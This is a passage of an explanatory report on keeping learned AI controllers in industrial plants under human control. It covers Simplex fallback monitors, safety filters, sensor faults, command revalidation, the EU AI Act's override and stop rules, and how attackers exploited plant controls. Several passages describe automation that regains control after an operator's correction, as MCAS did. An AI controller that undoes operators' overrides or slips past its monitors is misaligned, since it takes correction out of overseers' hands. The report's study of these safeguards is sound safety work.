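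The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) contains the government's worked example for this column, which describes only the advisory version, where a person decides whether to use each setting. In another example, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the controller acts directly and must warn when the plant is outside the conditions it has learned. The summary lists no such warning for the butadiene column, but one would be worth adding because some sensor faults produce combinations of readings that never occurred in training.

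The assessment was not fully independent either. A Yokogawa manager and the plant owner's head of production engineering had both served on a committee that drew up the guidelines. Their experience probably improved the guidelines, but an outside assessor would have been more likely to ask about the missing sensor tests.

### Beer, oil and faster controllers

Yokogawa has since used FKDPP elsewhere, though it has published less about those projects. Its consultant told Chemical Processing in 2025 that a trial at a Japanese craft brewery cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240, and that a project with the oil company Aramco used several learned agents to control one facility. Japan's guidelines would require a separate assessment of each agent. Engineers would also need to test how the other agents respond when an operator stops one. The consultant said a typical deployment takes one to two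 years, much of it spent on testing.

ENEOS Materials' staff want to try the method on the polymerisation process that follows the column, which they expect to be difficult. Yokogawa has also used it to save energy at its own semiconductor factory.

The company also sells FKDPP for small controllers that can act every 0.01 seconds, and tells customers that they can build a model without advanced knowledge of AI. Nobody can approve each command at that speed, so a customer could not directly copy the six-month advisory stage at Yokkaichi. The customer could instead let the AI record its commands without carrying them out, as the hotel did, and have engineers review the recordings before connecting the AI to the equipment.

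## A simple controller standing by: the Simplex design

When operators at Yokkaichi stop the AI, they have to run the column's two valves themselves. In the Simplex architecture, a second controller takes over instead. A complex controller runs the plant because it performs better, while a simple one that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor tracks the plant and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the plant back to safety.

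### Upgrades that can't bring down the plant

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade control software while a plant keeps running. It illustrates the need with an anecdote about a factory where researchers had found a fairly minor software change that would improve yield and quality. The line manager refused it because the technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last change to them had shut the process down.

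Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote doesn't give engineers a safe way to upgrade it. If they upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug. Sha and colleagues instead let the controllers give different outputs, as long as the plant stays within stated limits. They demonstrated this on a computer balancing an upright pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into its control software. In *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

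The simple controller doesn't have to match the complex one's performance. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

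Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command. Nobody then has to prove that the complex controller is right, so it could be a neural network or a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that gives morphine when the patient presses a button and has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### When the monitor has to switch

A plant can still be within its limits when no controller can keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour, two feet away from it. They therefore distinguish allowed states, which are within the limits, from safe states, from which a given controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. The monitor has to switch controllers before the plant leaves the safe states.

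Suppose the level in the 1 m tank must stay below 0.90 m and can rise by at most 0.02 m a second. The monitor checks it every 5 seconds, and the fallback controller needs 3 seconds to shut the inlet. If the level is just under the switching point at one check, it can rise for 5 seconds before the next and for 3 more while the valve closes. The switching point must therefore be no higher than

0.90 − 0.02 × (5 + 3) = 0.74 m

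If the sensor can read up to 0.05 m too low, the switching point drops to 0.69 m.

Faster checks let the complex controller operate over a wider range. With a check every second and a perfect sensor, the monitor could wait until 0.82 m before switching. Switching takes longer when several computers have to agree. In Sha and colleagues' version with three computers, replacing a controller that breaks the rules can take two sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable. With 5-second periods and a perfect sensor, the monitor would have to switch at 0.64 m.

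These numbers assume the worst possible inflow. If the monitor has information that the next command will raise the level by only 0.01 m a second, it can allow that command at levels up to 0.82 m. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use a similar idea to keep a delivery robot within 1 m of its path. They calculate in advance where several simple controllers can recover on different bends, and the monitor looks up the results for the bend ahead. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

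The guarantee also depends on the plant behaving as the engineers expected. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. If a blocked outlet made the level in our tank rise at 0.03 m a second, the level could reach 0.93 m even with a perfect sensor and a switching point of 0.69 m. Their design adds a fallback that tolerates such changes better.

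### Altering a command instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the complex controller in charge but changes its unsafe commands as little as possible. Suppose the true level is steady at 0.80 m and the controller commands the valve to open fully, which would raise the level by 0.02 m a second. With 0.10 m to spare and 8 seconds of filling to allow for, the filter limits the rise to 0.0125 m a second. At the next check it may have to shut the valve completely. A Simplex monitor with a fixed switching point would already have switched to the fallback at 0.74 m.

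The filter interferes less but needs more computation, because it has to find the smallest acceptable change in every control period. For some machines, nobody can guarantee that the calculation will finish in time. Jäger and colleagues also warn that small fluctuations near a limit can switch the correction on and off rapidly, wearing out valves and motors.

Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the plant approaches its limit. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) describes a filter that does this smoothly for a class of simple plant models. Without a safety proof like the paper's, blending can be dangerous. If one controller commands an 80% valve opening and the other commands the valve shut, an even mix leaves it 40% open and the tank may keep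 filling.

### What a false reading does to the guarantee

Sha and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the state of the plant. That assumption fails in most of the accidents described so far. The table shows how high the tank's level could rise with a switching point of 0.69 m when the sensor reads too low:

| Sensor reads low by | True level when the reading is 0.69 m | Highest possible level |
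|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.69 m | 0.85 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.74 m | 0.90 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.79 m | 0.95 m |
| 0.15 m | 0.84 m | 1.00 m, the rim |
| 0.30 m | 0.99 m | Overflow |

Beyond 0.05 m the guarantee no longer holds, even though the monitor and both controllers are working as designed. Switching earlier by hand might not help, because the fallback uses the same sensor to control the level.

Simplex was originally a defence against bad software, so it copes poorly with faults in hardware that both controllers share. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that the safety case for such a system must examine any shared sensors, power supplies and processors.

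The most direct remedy is a second level sensor of a different kind. If the monitor acts on the higher of the two readings, it still works when one sensor reads low by any amount, as long as the other stays within its 0.05 m allowance. A sensor that reads too high will cause unnecessary switches to the simple controller, which is the same trade-off as with a one-out-of-two trip. The monitor can also treat a difference of more than 0.10 m as a fault, because two sensors within their allowances can't differ by more than that.

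The fallback also needs reliable sensor readings. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) builds a second controller that uses only sensors assumed to be free from attack. This works if engineers choose the right sensors. The assumption would be more believable if those sensors had separate wiring and used a different measuring principle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex design to perception in autonomous machines, where using different algorithms or types of sensor can reduce the failures that the main system and the fallback share.

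Some fallbacks need no measurement. For Wen's tank, the obvious one is to shut the inlet. Another is to fix the valve half open, which lets the level settle at 0.50 m whatever the sensor reads. If the inflow were 10% higher than expected, the level would settle at about 0.61 m, and the inflow would have to be about 34% higher than expected for the level to reach 0.90 m. This fallback would still fail if the outlet were blocked, and few industrial processes tolerate a fixed setting this well.

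Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) describe a fallback for more complicated machines that comes fairly close to working without sensors. It keeps a machine safe while its computer repeatedly restarts, and it may need to update the actuator only once after each restart. It presumably still needs a correct sensor reading to choose that command.

### A conventional controller running in parallel

In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a fallback in regular industrial use. Their company, Liveline Technologies, controls polymer production for the car industry. For each product, one neural network predicts how the process will respond, and a reinforcement learning controller trains on those predictions. The system has been in production since 2023 and manages more than 200 pairs of networks and controllers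 on ten production lines.

A conventional PID controller runs in parallel with the learned controller at all times. It reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The PID controller takes over if the learned controller is unavailable or produces a setpoint outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides it. Operators therefore don't have to run the process by hand after stopping the learned controller.

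The paper compares the controllers by a standard measure, the distance between the process average and the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. The learned controllers scored 3.37 to 3.81, which is 10% to 25% higher than the tuned PID controllers' 3.05. The PID fallback also performed very well, since a score of 3.05 puts the average about nine standard deviations from the nearest limit. The score for running without control, 2.63, comes from a simulation using the predictive model.

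The system retrains each product's models about three times a quarter, and 22% of retrained models fail their tests before deployment. The fallback has taken over while models were being replaced. It also took over in one early deployment, when the learned setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with. Production continued each time. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers, but they do not say how often the fallback was needed.

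To make overrides rarer, the company lowers a new controller's score the more it departs from the operators' usual practice. When the company removed this penalty at one site for six months, operators overrode 23% of the new controllers, even though these had passed the accuracy tests. The trial covered only 15 controllers, and 23% of 15 isn't a whole number, so the percentage must have some other basis. The penalty also counts against a controller that finds a better but unfamiliar way to run the process.

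The conditions for switching are narrower than in Simplex. An output within range can still be wrong for the current state of the plant, and a false sensor reading would also make a PID controller using that sensor respond wrongly. Gu and colleagues list miscalibrated sensors as a manufacturing problem but do not report testing the fallback with a false reading.

### Checking an approved command again

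A command can also become unsafe after somebody approves it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly line where a language model decides to restart a stopped conveyor. While the command waits for an operator's confirmation, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The approved command is still valid in form, but carrying it out could start the conveyor while someone is working on it.

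In their design, each command carries the time of the decision, how long the command remains valid, and the conditions it assumes, such as "the line is running" and "the gripper is open". Software checks these conditions again just before releasing the command. This check isn't quite enough, because the software uses a copy of the plant's state that can be out of date.

The team tested this with an emulated controller that ran its program every 10 milliseconds. They paused the line within 200 milliseconds of submitting a command. With only the check against the copy, 567 of 1,100 commands acted on a paused line. When the controller checked its own state in the same program cycle that carried out the command, none of 1,100 did. That second result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software was built correctly. The first depends on when the researchers chose to pause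 the line, so it isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in real factories.

An operator might also pause the line and restart it before the command arrives. The command's conditions are then true again, but someone may have moved a part during the pause. In this test, a simple interlock that checked whether the line was running let through 285 of 1,000 commands, while the team's stricter method let none through. The stricter method gives the line's state a version number that goes up with every change. Each command carries the number that was current when the software last checked its conditions, and the controller refuses the command if the number has changed.

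The version number must change only when something the command depends on changes. When it also increased with three fast-changing variables that the command didn't use, between 37% and 100% of valid commands failed to run. The controller rejected none of 800 valid commands when the number tracked only the line's state.

This matters more the longer commands wait. In one factory's records, the state of the machine rarely changed within a minute of a decision. After an hour, it had changed for 5% to 43% of decisions, depending on how the work was scheduled. The check is therefore most useful when a person has to approve each action, since approval takes time.

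D'Agati and colleagues tested only software controllers, without physical equipment. Their method also compares recorded values, so it can't detect when those values are wrong. If an operator approves filling a tank while a stuck gauge reads 0.50 m, the gauge will still read 0.50 m at execution and the command will pass.

### Handing over, and handing back

Switching controllers can disturb a plant even when both controllers are good. If the complex controller holds a valve at 60% and the fallback calculates 20%, the valve jumps by 40 percentage points. Running the fallback in parallel can make this worse if the fallback keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. To prevent the jump, the idle controller tracks the actual valve position, as a controller does when its loop is in manual, so it starts from 60% when it takes over.

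For planned upgrades, Sha and colleagues feed live data to the new software but don't use its output until it has settled. An emergency switch can't wait for that. Smoothing the change also takes time, which the switching point has to allow for. If smoothing makes the tank's valve close 5 seconds later, the switching point must fall by another 0.10 m, from 0.69 to 0.59 m. When a limit is close, a sudden movement usually does less harm than a delayed one.

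The return to the complex controller needs a different threshold. If both switches happened at 0.69 m, ripples on the surface could make control pass back and forth every few seconds. A return threshold of 0.55 m keeps small ripples from causing this repeated switching. Some designs also impose a minimum time between switches.

Neither measure fixes a faulty controller. A controller that always opens the valve fully would raise the level from 0.55 to 0.69 m in about 7 seconds. The fallback would then take over, but the faulty controller would regain control as soon as the fallback had lowered the level, and the cycle would repeat. Limiting switches per hour would end the cycle by keeping the fallback in control until a person had investigated.

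In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) observe that existing designs did not support switching back from the simple controller, and propose one that does. The robot controller of Jäger and colleagues also hands back automatically, once the robot is well inside the region where recovery is certain. An automatic return is reasonable after a brief disturbance such as a sharp bend, but much riskier after a sensor fault, because the reading that shows a recovery may be the false one. A person should have to approve the return after a sensor fault, and also after an operator's override, as with the cooling system whose supplier had to flip a switch. Otherwise the automation can undo the operator's decision, as MCAS did.

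### When stopping is dangerous

Many fallbacks stop the equipment, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the complex controller, and the fallback was a simple manoeuvre that the aircraft could perform from almost any attitude.

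Industrial plants can have the same problem. Suppose our tank supplies cooling water to a reactor and must never fall below 0.20 m. With the inlet shut, the level drops by about 0.01 m a second, so a fallback that shuts the valve at 0.74 m leaves about a minute before the reactor is in danger. This plant needs a fallback that keeps controlling the level, and a second switching point for low levels. If opening the valve also takes 3 seconds, that point is 0.28 m, or 0.33 m with the allowance for sensor error.

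The complex controller may then operate only between readings of 0.33 and 0.69 m. A larger allowance for sensor error narrows this range from both ends, and an allowance of 0.23 m eliminates it. Where shutting down is safe, engineers can make up for a poor sensor by stopping earlier. Shutting down isn't safe here, so they have to improve the measurement or find a fallback that doesn't need it, such as the half-open valve.

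Rules that give stop commands priority need the same care. The system that D'Agati and colleagues built never holds back a command classed as a stop, even if its information about the plant is out of date. It also cancels any earlier command to restart the same equipment. In a test with delayed restart commands, 238 of 330 went out after the stop without this rule, and none did with it. That priority is right for a conveyor, but an unchecked stop of a reactor's cooling pump could cause an accident, so engineers have to decide for each machine which commands may skip the check.

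## What governments ask for: the 2025 joint guidance and the EU AI Act

Google, ENEOS Materials and Liveline Technologies mostly decided for themselves how people could stop their learned controllers, but governments have begun to set out what they expect. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary joint guidance on AI in industrial plants. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for such systems don't apply until December 2027. Safety equipment also has to meet older engineering standards, which are harder for a learned model to satisfy than the guidance or the Act.

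### The joint guidance

CISA wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. None of the nine agencies regulates plant safety, and much of the text is about hackers and data, but several recommendations apply directly to false readings and overrides.

One measure is to train staff to check an AI system's output against something else, such as a vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Staff should also know what to do if the output is wrong. This is cheap, and Lieberman used a local gauge in this way to find the blocked pressure connection at Texas City.

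Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies want points where a person has to step in. A safety threshold, the output of an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this intervention. On the 1 m tank, for example, the AI might move the setpoint freely between 0.40 and 0.60 m but need approval to go further. It might also need approval when a second gauge disagrees with the first by more than 0.10 m, or when the tank goes from normal running to cleaning. If the main sensor read 0.30 m too low, the setpoint and the reading would both look normal, so only the comparison with the second gauge would trigger human intervention.

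The agencies also ask owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output no longer meets performance or safety limits. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual operation, and emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance gives no figures for the thresholds. That is reasonable, since an office cooling system and a reactor need different ones, but a company could follow the advice and still set a threshold so loose that it never triggers.

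The strictest recommendation is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Taken literally, it would discourage both BCOOLER and the butadiene controller. In its own announcement, NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop only for "critical decisions", which is easier to apply.

The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, because it can produce plausible but false information. The assembly line that D'Agati and colleagues describe comes close to what the agencies advise against, since a language model decides to restart a conveyor, although an operator and ordinary software both check the command. Language models have improved a great deal since the agencies wrote this, which weakens their argument about false information. But a safety function also needs evidence that it will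 work in rare emergencies, and better answers on average don't provide that evidence.

The agencies state that following the joint guidance is voluntary. Some of its advice could still become binding through contracts. Buyers can insist that the operator decides when AI features are on or off, and that the vendor reports any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

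### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The relevant entry (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

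Chemical plants are not on that list, so a European copy of the Yokkaichi controller would probably count as high-risk only through the product route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component to one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The amended Article 6, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that saves electricity at a waterworks could therefore qualify if a mistake could also put too much chlorine in the water.

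Whether the Annex III entry applies also depends on who uses the AI. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the government must have designated that organisation as a "critical entity". Two waterworks could therefore run identical software and have different duties. This spares small utilities some paperwork, even though their customers also depend on safe water.

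The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
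| Detection of anomalies in grid data, for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
| Warnings of coming power cuts | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm |
| Prediction of gas pipeline maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

Under the first row, a learned measurement counts as safety equipment, which strengthens the case for sensor checking. The two rows on grid anomalies are hard to tell apart because an operator who checks an anomaly is usually about to make a decision about stability.

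The reasoning about power-cut warnings is weaker still. The Commission argues that a false warning would not itself cause a power cut, but a missing warning might, as in 2003, when FirstEnergy's alarms stayed silent. The Commission also accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, yet it leaves such forecasts out.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the consequences of a failure can be enough to make a system a safety component, even if safety was never its purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasting example. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

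### Understanding, overriding and stopping: Article 14

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

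The EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. It therefore doesn't require a person to approve every action a plant controller takes.

Shutting the inlet to a reactor's cooling-water tank would not count as stopping "in a safe state", so designers have to provide a suitable fallback.

Article 14 doesn't require an override to last. A learned controller could start moving a valve again soon after each correction, as MCAS did with the stabiliser, and arguably still meet the wording on reversing outputs, as long as it also had a working stop.

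Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The operators at Yokkaichi were unsure of their authority, which a European waterworks could grant in one written sentence.

### Robustness and bad inputs: Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. A level sensor that reads 0.30 m too low is such a fault. But the article doesn't mention sensors, and it names redundancy and backup plans only as possible ways of achieving robustness. A provider could comply with a range check alone if an assessor accepted it, even though a range check wouldn't catch this error.

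Providers of systems that keep learning in service must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This risk is quite relevant to BCOOLER because it trained on data from its own operation.

In most plants the sensors belong to the user, and the AI supplier may never see them. Under Article 26, a user that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This wording suits training data and loan applications better than sensor readings. A reading from a drifting level sensor is relevant and may be representative of that sensor's other readings, even though it is wrong.

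Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and their late arrival is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

### The dates as of December 2026

The July 2026 amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for safety components of products under Annex I is now 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

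Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, not to each unit, so a waterworks could install a new unit in 2035 without meeting the high-risk rules if the supplier sold the first one in November 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were already in use, which should cover at least some of the AI in publicly run water systems.

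Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who objected to this arrangement before it was adopted. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for selling risky systems early. The problem is probably worse for industrial control systems than for office software, because control equipment often stays in service for decades.

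Changing a working control system carries its own risk, as the edits to Taum Sauk's trip logic showed, so there is a fair argument for leaving installed systems alone. That argument doesn't apply to new units sold years later. For controllers that retrain, somebody will also have to decide when retraining amounts to a new design.

### Machinery gets its own rules

The same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery regulation 2023 1230 what the digital omnibus on AI changes* that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

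industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions, calls the move alarming and objects to the narrower definition of safety components as well. Its concern is reasonable, because nobody can judge the new requirements until the Commission has written them. However, the amendment obliges the Commission to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 15, so it can't simply drop override and robustness.

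The Machinery Regulation also has its own rule, which applies from January 2027. Machines whose control systems have "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct them to keep them safe. This binding rule will therefore apply to robots and packaging lines almost a year before the AI Act's duties apply to waterworks. In energy, North America's ride-through standard for inverters is also binding and should reduce trips caused by false frequency readings, but it applies whether or not an inverter uses AI.

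### Why safety standards give a learned model little credit

Engineers who design trips and interlocks work mainly from two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both were written before people expected neural networks to be used in safety functions.

IEC 61508 mentions AI once in its tables of software techniques, where it marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended above SIL 1. The entry covers only that technique, and a developer may still use it after justifying it to the assessor, although people sometimes cite the entry as a ban on AI.

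The greater obstacle is evidence. A transmitter wears out at some average rate, which the formula LT/2 describes, whereas software gives the wrong answer every time a particular situation arises. The standards therefore call for evidence that the requirements are complete, that the program carries out each one and that tests cover them.

If a trip shuts the tank's inlet at 0.90 m, a reviewer can read the whole rule in a minute and test it just below, at and above the limit. A neural network trained on plant records has no line of code that corresponds to this rule, and its behaviour at 0.91 m may depend on the temperature, the outflow and what was in the records.

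Developers could instead test the model many times and count failures. If it fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Pushing that chance down to 5% takes roughly 3/p tests:

| Level | Failure probability must be below | Tests in a row without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |

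A simulator could run 3,000 tests overnight, but they count only if they resemble the emergencies the plant will face, including those in which a sensor is wrong. Few plants have had enough emergencies for anyone to check this. Retraining also produces a different model, so the tests have to be run again. BCOOLER, which retrained daily, would have needed 300 new tests every day to support a claim of SIL 2, and passing them would still not have met the standard's other requirements.

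In 2024 the bodies that publish these standards issued ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function, from systems that can make safety decisions automatically to systems kept separate enough to have no effect on safety. A middle group covers systems that are outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. The butadiene controller seems to belong in this group, because if it let the liquid rise more often, the interlocks would have to act more often.

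The report also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that developers can assess under existing standards, technology that they can assess with additional methods, and technology for which they have no adequate methods. A small decision tree might fall in the first class and a large neural network in the last. In one design the report discusses, a separate supervising function keeps the AI within safe limits, much as Simplex does. The plant can then claim safety credit for that simpler function. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

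Under IEC 61511, a plant may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from a protective function in its ordinary control system, however good the software is. That cap would apply to a learned detector running in the DCS. The cap is roughly in line with Japan's guidelines, which rate learned software no higher than SIL 1.

CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that most international AI standards are designed for office computing. An owner can therefore follow the joint guidance in full and still have a system that no assessor would accept as a safety trip.

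### Approval is slow, and supervision depends on noticing

Keeping a human in the loop works when decisions are rare, as they were during the butadiene controller's advisory stage. If one operator had ten such controllers, each making a decision every 15 minutes, and spent a minute checking each decision, the checks would take 40 minutes of every hour. At BCOOLER's pace of one decision every five minutes, each hour's decisions would take 120 minutes to check, so the operator would either fall behind or approve commands without reading them. Google's data-centre operators had a similar problem.

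A human on the loop doesn't have this workload but must notice the problem and understand it. The pilots in the flight simulator often failed to do this, even after rehearsing. An operator whose screen shows a tank exactly on target has no reason to press Article 14's stop button.

Plants can avoid some of this by having people approve limits instead of individual actions. An operator or engineer might approve the range of setpoints, the version of the model and the conditions for its use, and the controller could then act within them. Software would stop it at those limits without waiting for a person to notice. The agencies' intervention points and Liveline's permitted ranges both work this way. If the reading used to check whether the plant is within the limits is wrong, the software may not stop the controller, so at least one limit should depend on a separate sensor.

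### The case for a compulsory override

The research and consulting firm Gartner wants secure override modes in all critical systems that combine computers with physical equipment. Its 2026 forecast, reported by Voice&Data, is that a misconfigured AI could shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner analyst Wam Voster argues for a "kill switch" that only authorised operators can use. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its forecast is better treated as a scenario than as an estimate of risk.

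The scenario is plausible. An AI that balances supply and demand on a grid might mistake ordinary fluctuations for instability and cut off whole regions. A kill switch could stop it from cutting off more, but the first customers would lose power before anyone reached the switch. Gartner also recommends testing changes on a full simulation of the system and being able to roll them back. Those measures would probably prevent more harm from a bad configuration than the switch would.

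A better argument for a legal requirement is that the existing rules leave gaps. The joint guidance is voluntary, and the AI Act leaves chemical plants off its list and exempts older systems. The basic requirement is not expensive either. Unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise, IEC 61511 already calls for a manual way to operate a safety system's valves without relying on its computer, such as an emergency stop button. Extending the idea to learned controllers would mean requiring a stop that lasts until a person cancels it, a fallback that staff have tested, and written permission to use both.

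Requiring an override by law can also lead companies to install a button just to satisfy inspectors, one that does nothing when pressed, like the emergency stop on Buncefield's screen. A rule on overrides should therefore require regular tests to confirm that the command reaches the equipment and works.

### When the override is the way in

Anything that lets an operator overrule a controller might also let an attacker do it. In December 2015 attackers took over the remote controls of Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the power by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A key switch on those controllers should have blocked changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

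Misuse by a plant's own staff is also a risk, as with the routine bypasses at Bayer CropScience and the accidental shutdown in the formaldehyde experiment.

It should be easy to stop a controller and hard to bypass an interlock, because an intruder can do more harm with a bypass. If an intruder stops a controller and the plant falls back safely, the owner loses some production. Bypassing an interlock removes the plant's protection, and the plant may show no sign of it.

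The voting rules for sensors can also apply to people. Suppose each of two operators has a one-in-ten chance of failing to act. If either can stop the controller, the stop fails only when both fail, or 1% of the time. If both must agree, it fails 19% of the time. The real difference will be smaller, because two people looking at the same false screen tend to make the same mistake. Still, requiring a second person's approval makes sense for a bypass but very little sense for an emergency stop. The exception is equipment that is dangerous to stop, such as a cooling pump or a power grid, where the stop command needs as much protection as the bypass.

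Voster's restriction to authorised operators also has a drawback, since an operator who forgets the password can't use the override. A hard-wired switch in the control room avoids this problem because anyone on shift can use it without a password, and it still keeps out intruders on the network.

CISA and its partners also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from human users, so that investigators can tell whether a command came from the AI or a person. They advise plants to prefer sending data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. This arrangement suits an AI that only advises, but one that moves valves needs a connection into the plant, so its stop switch should cut that connection as well.
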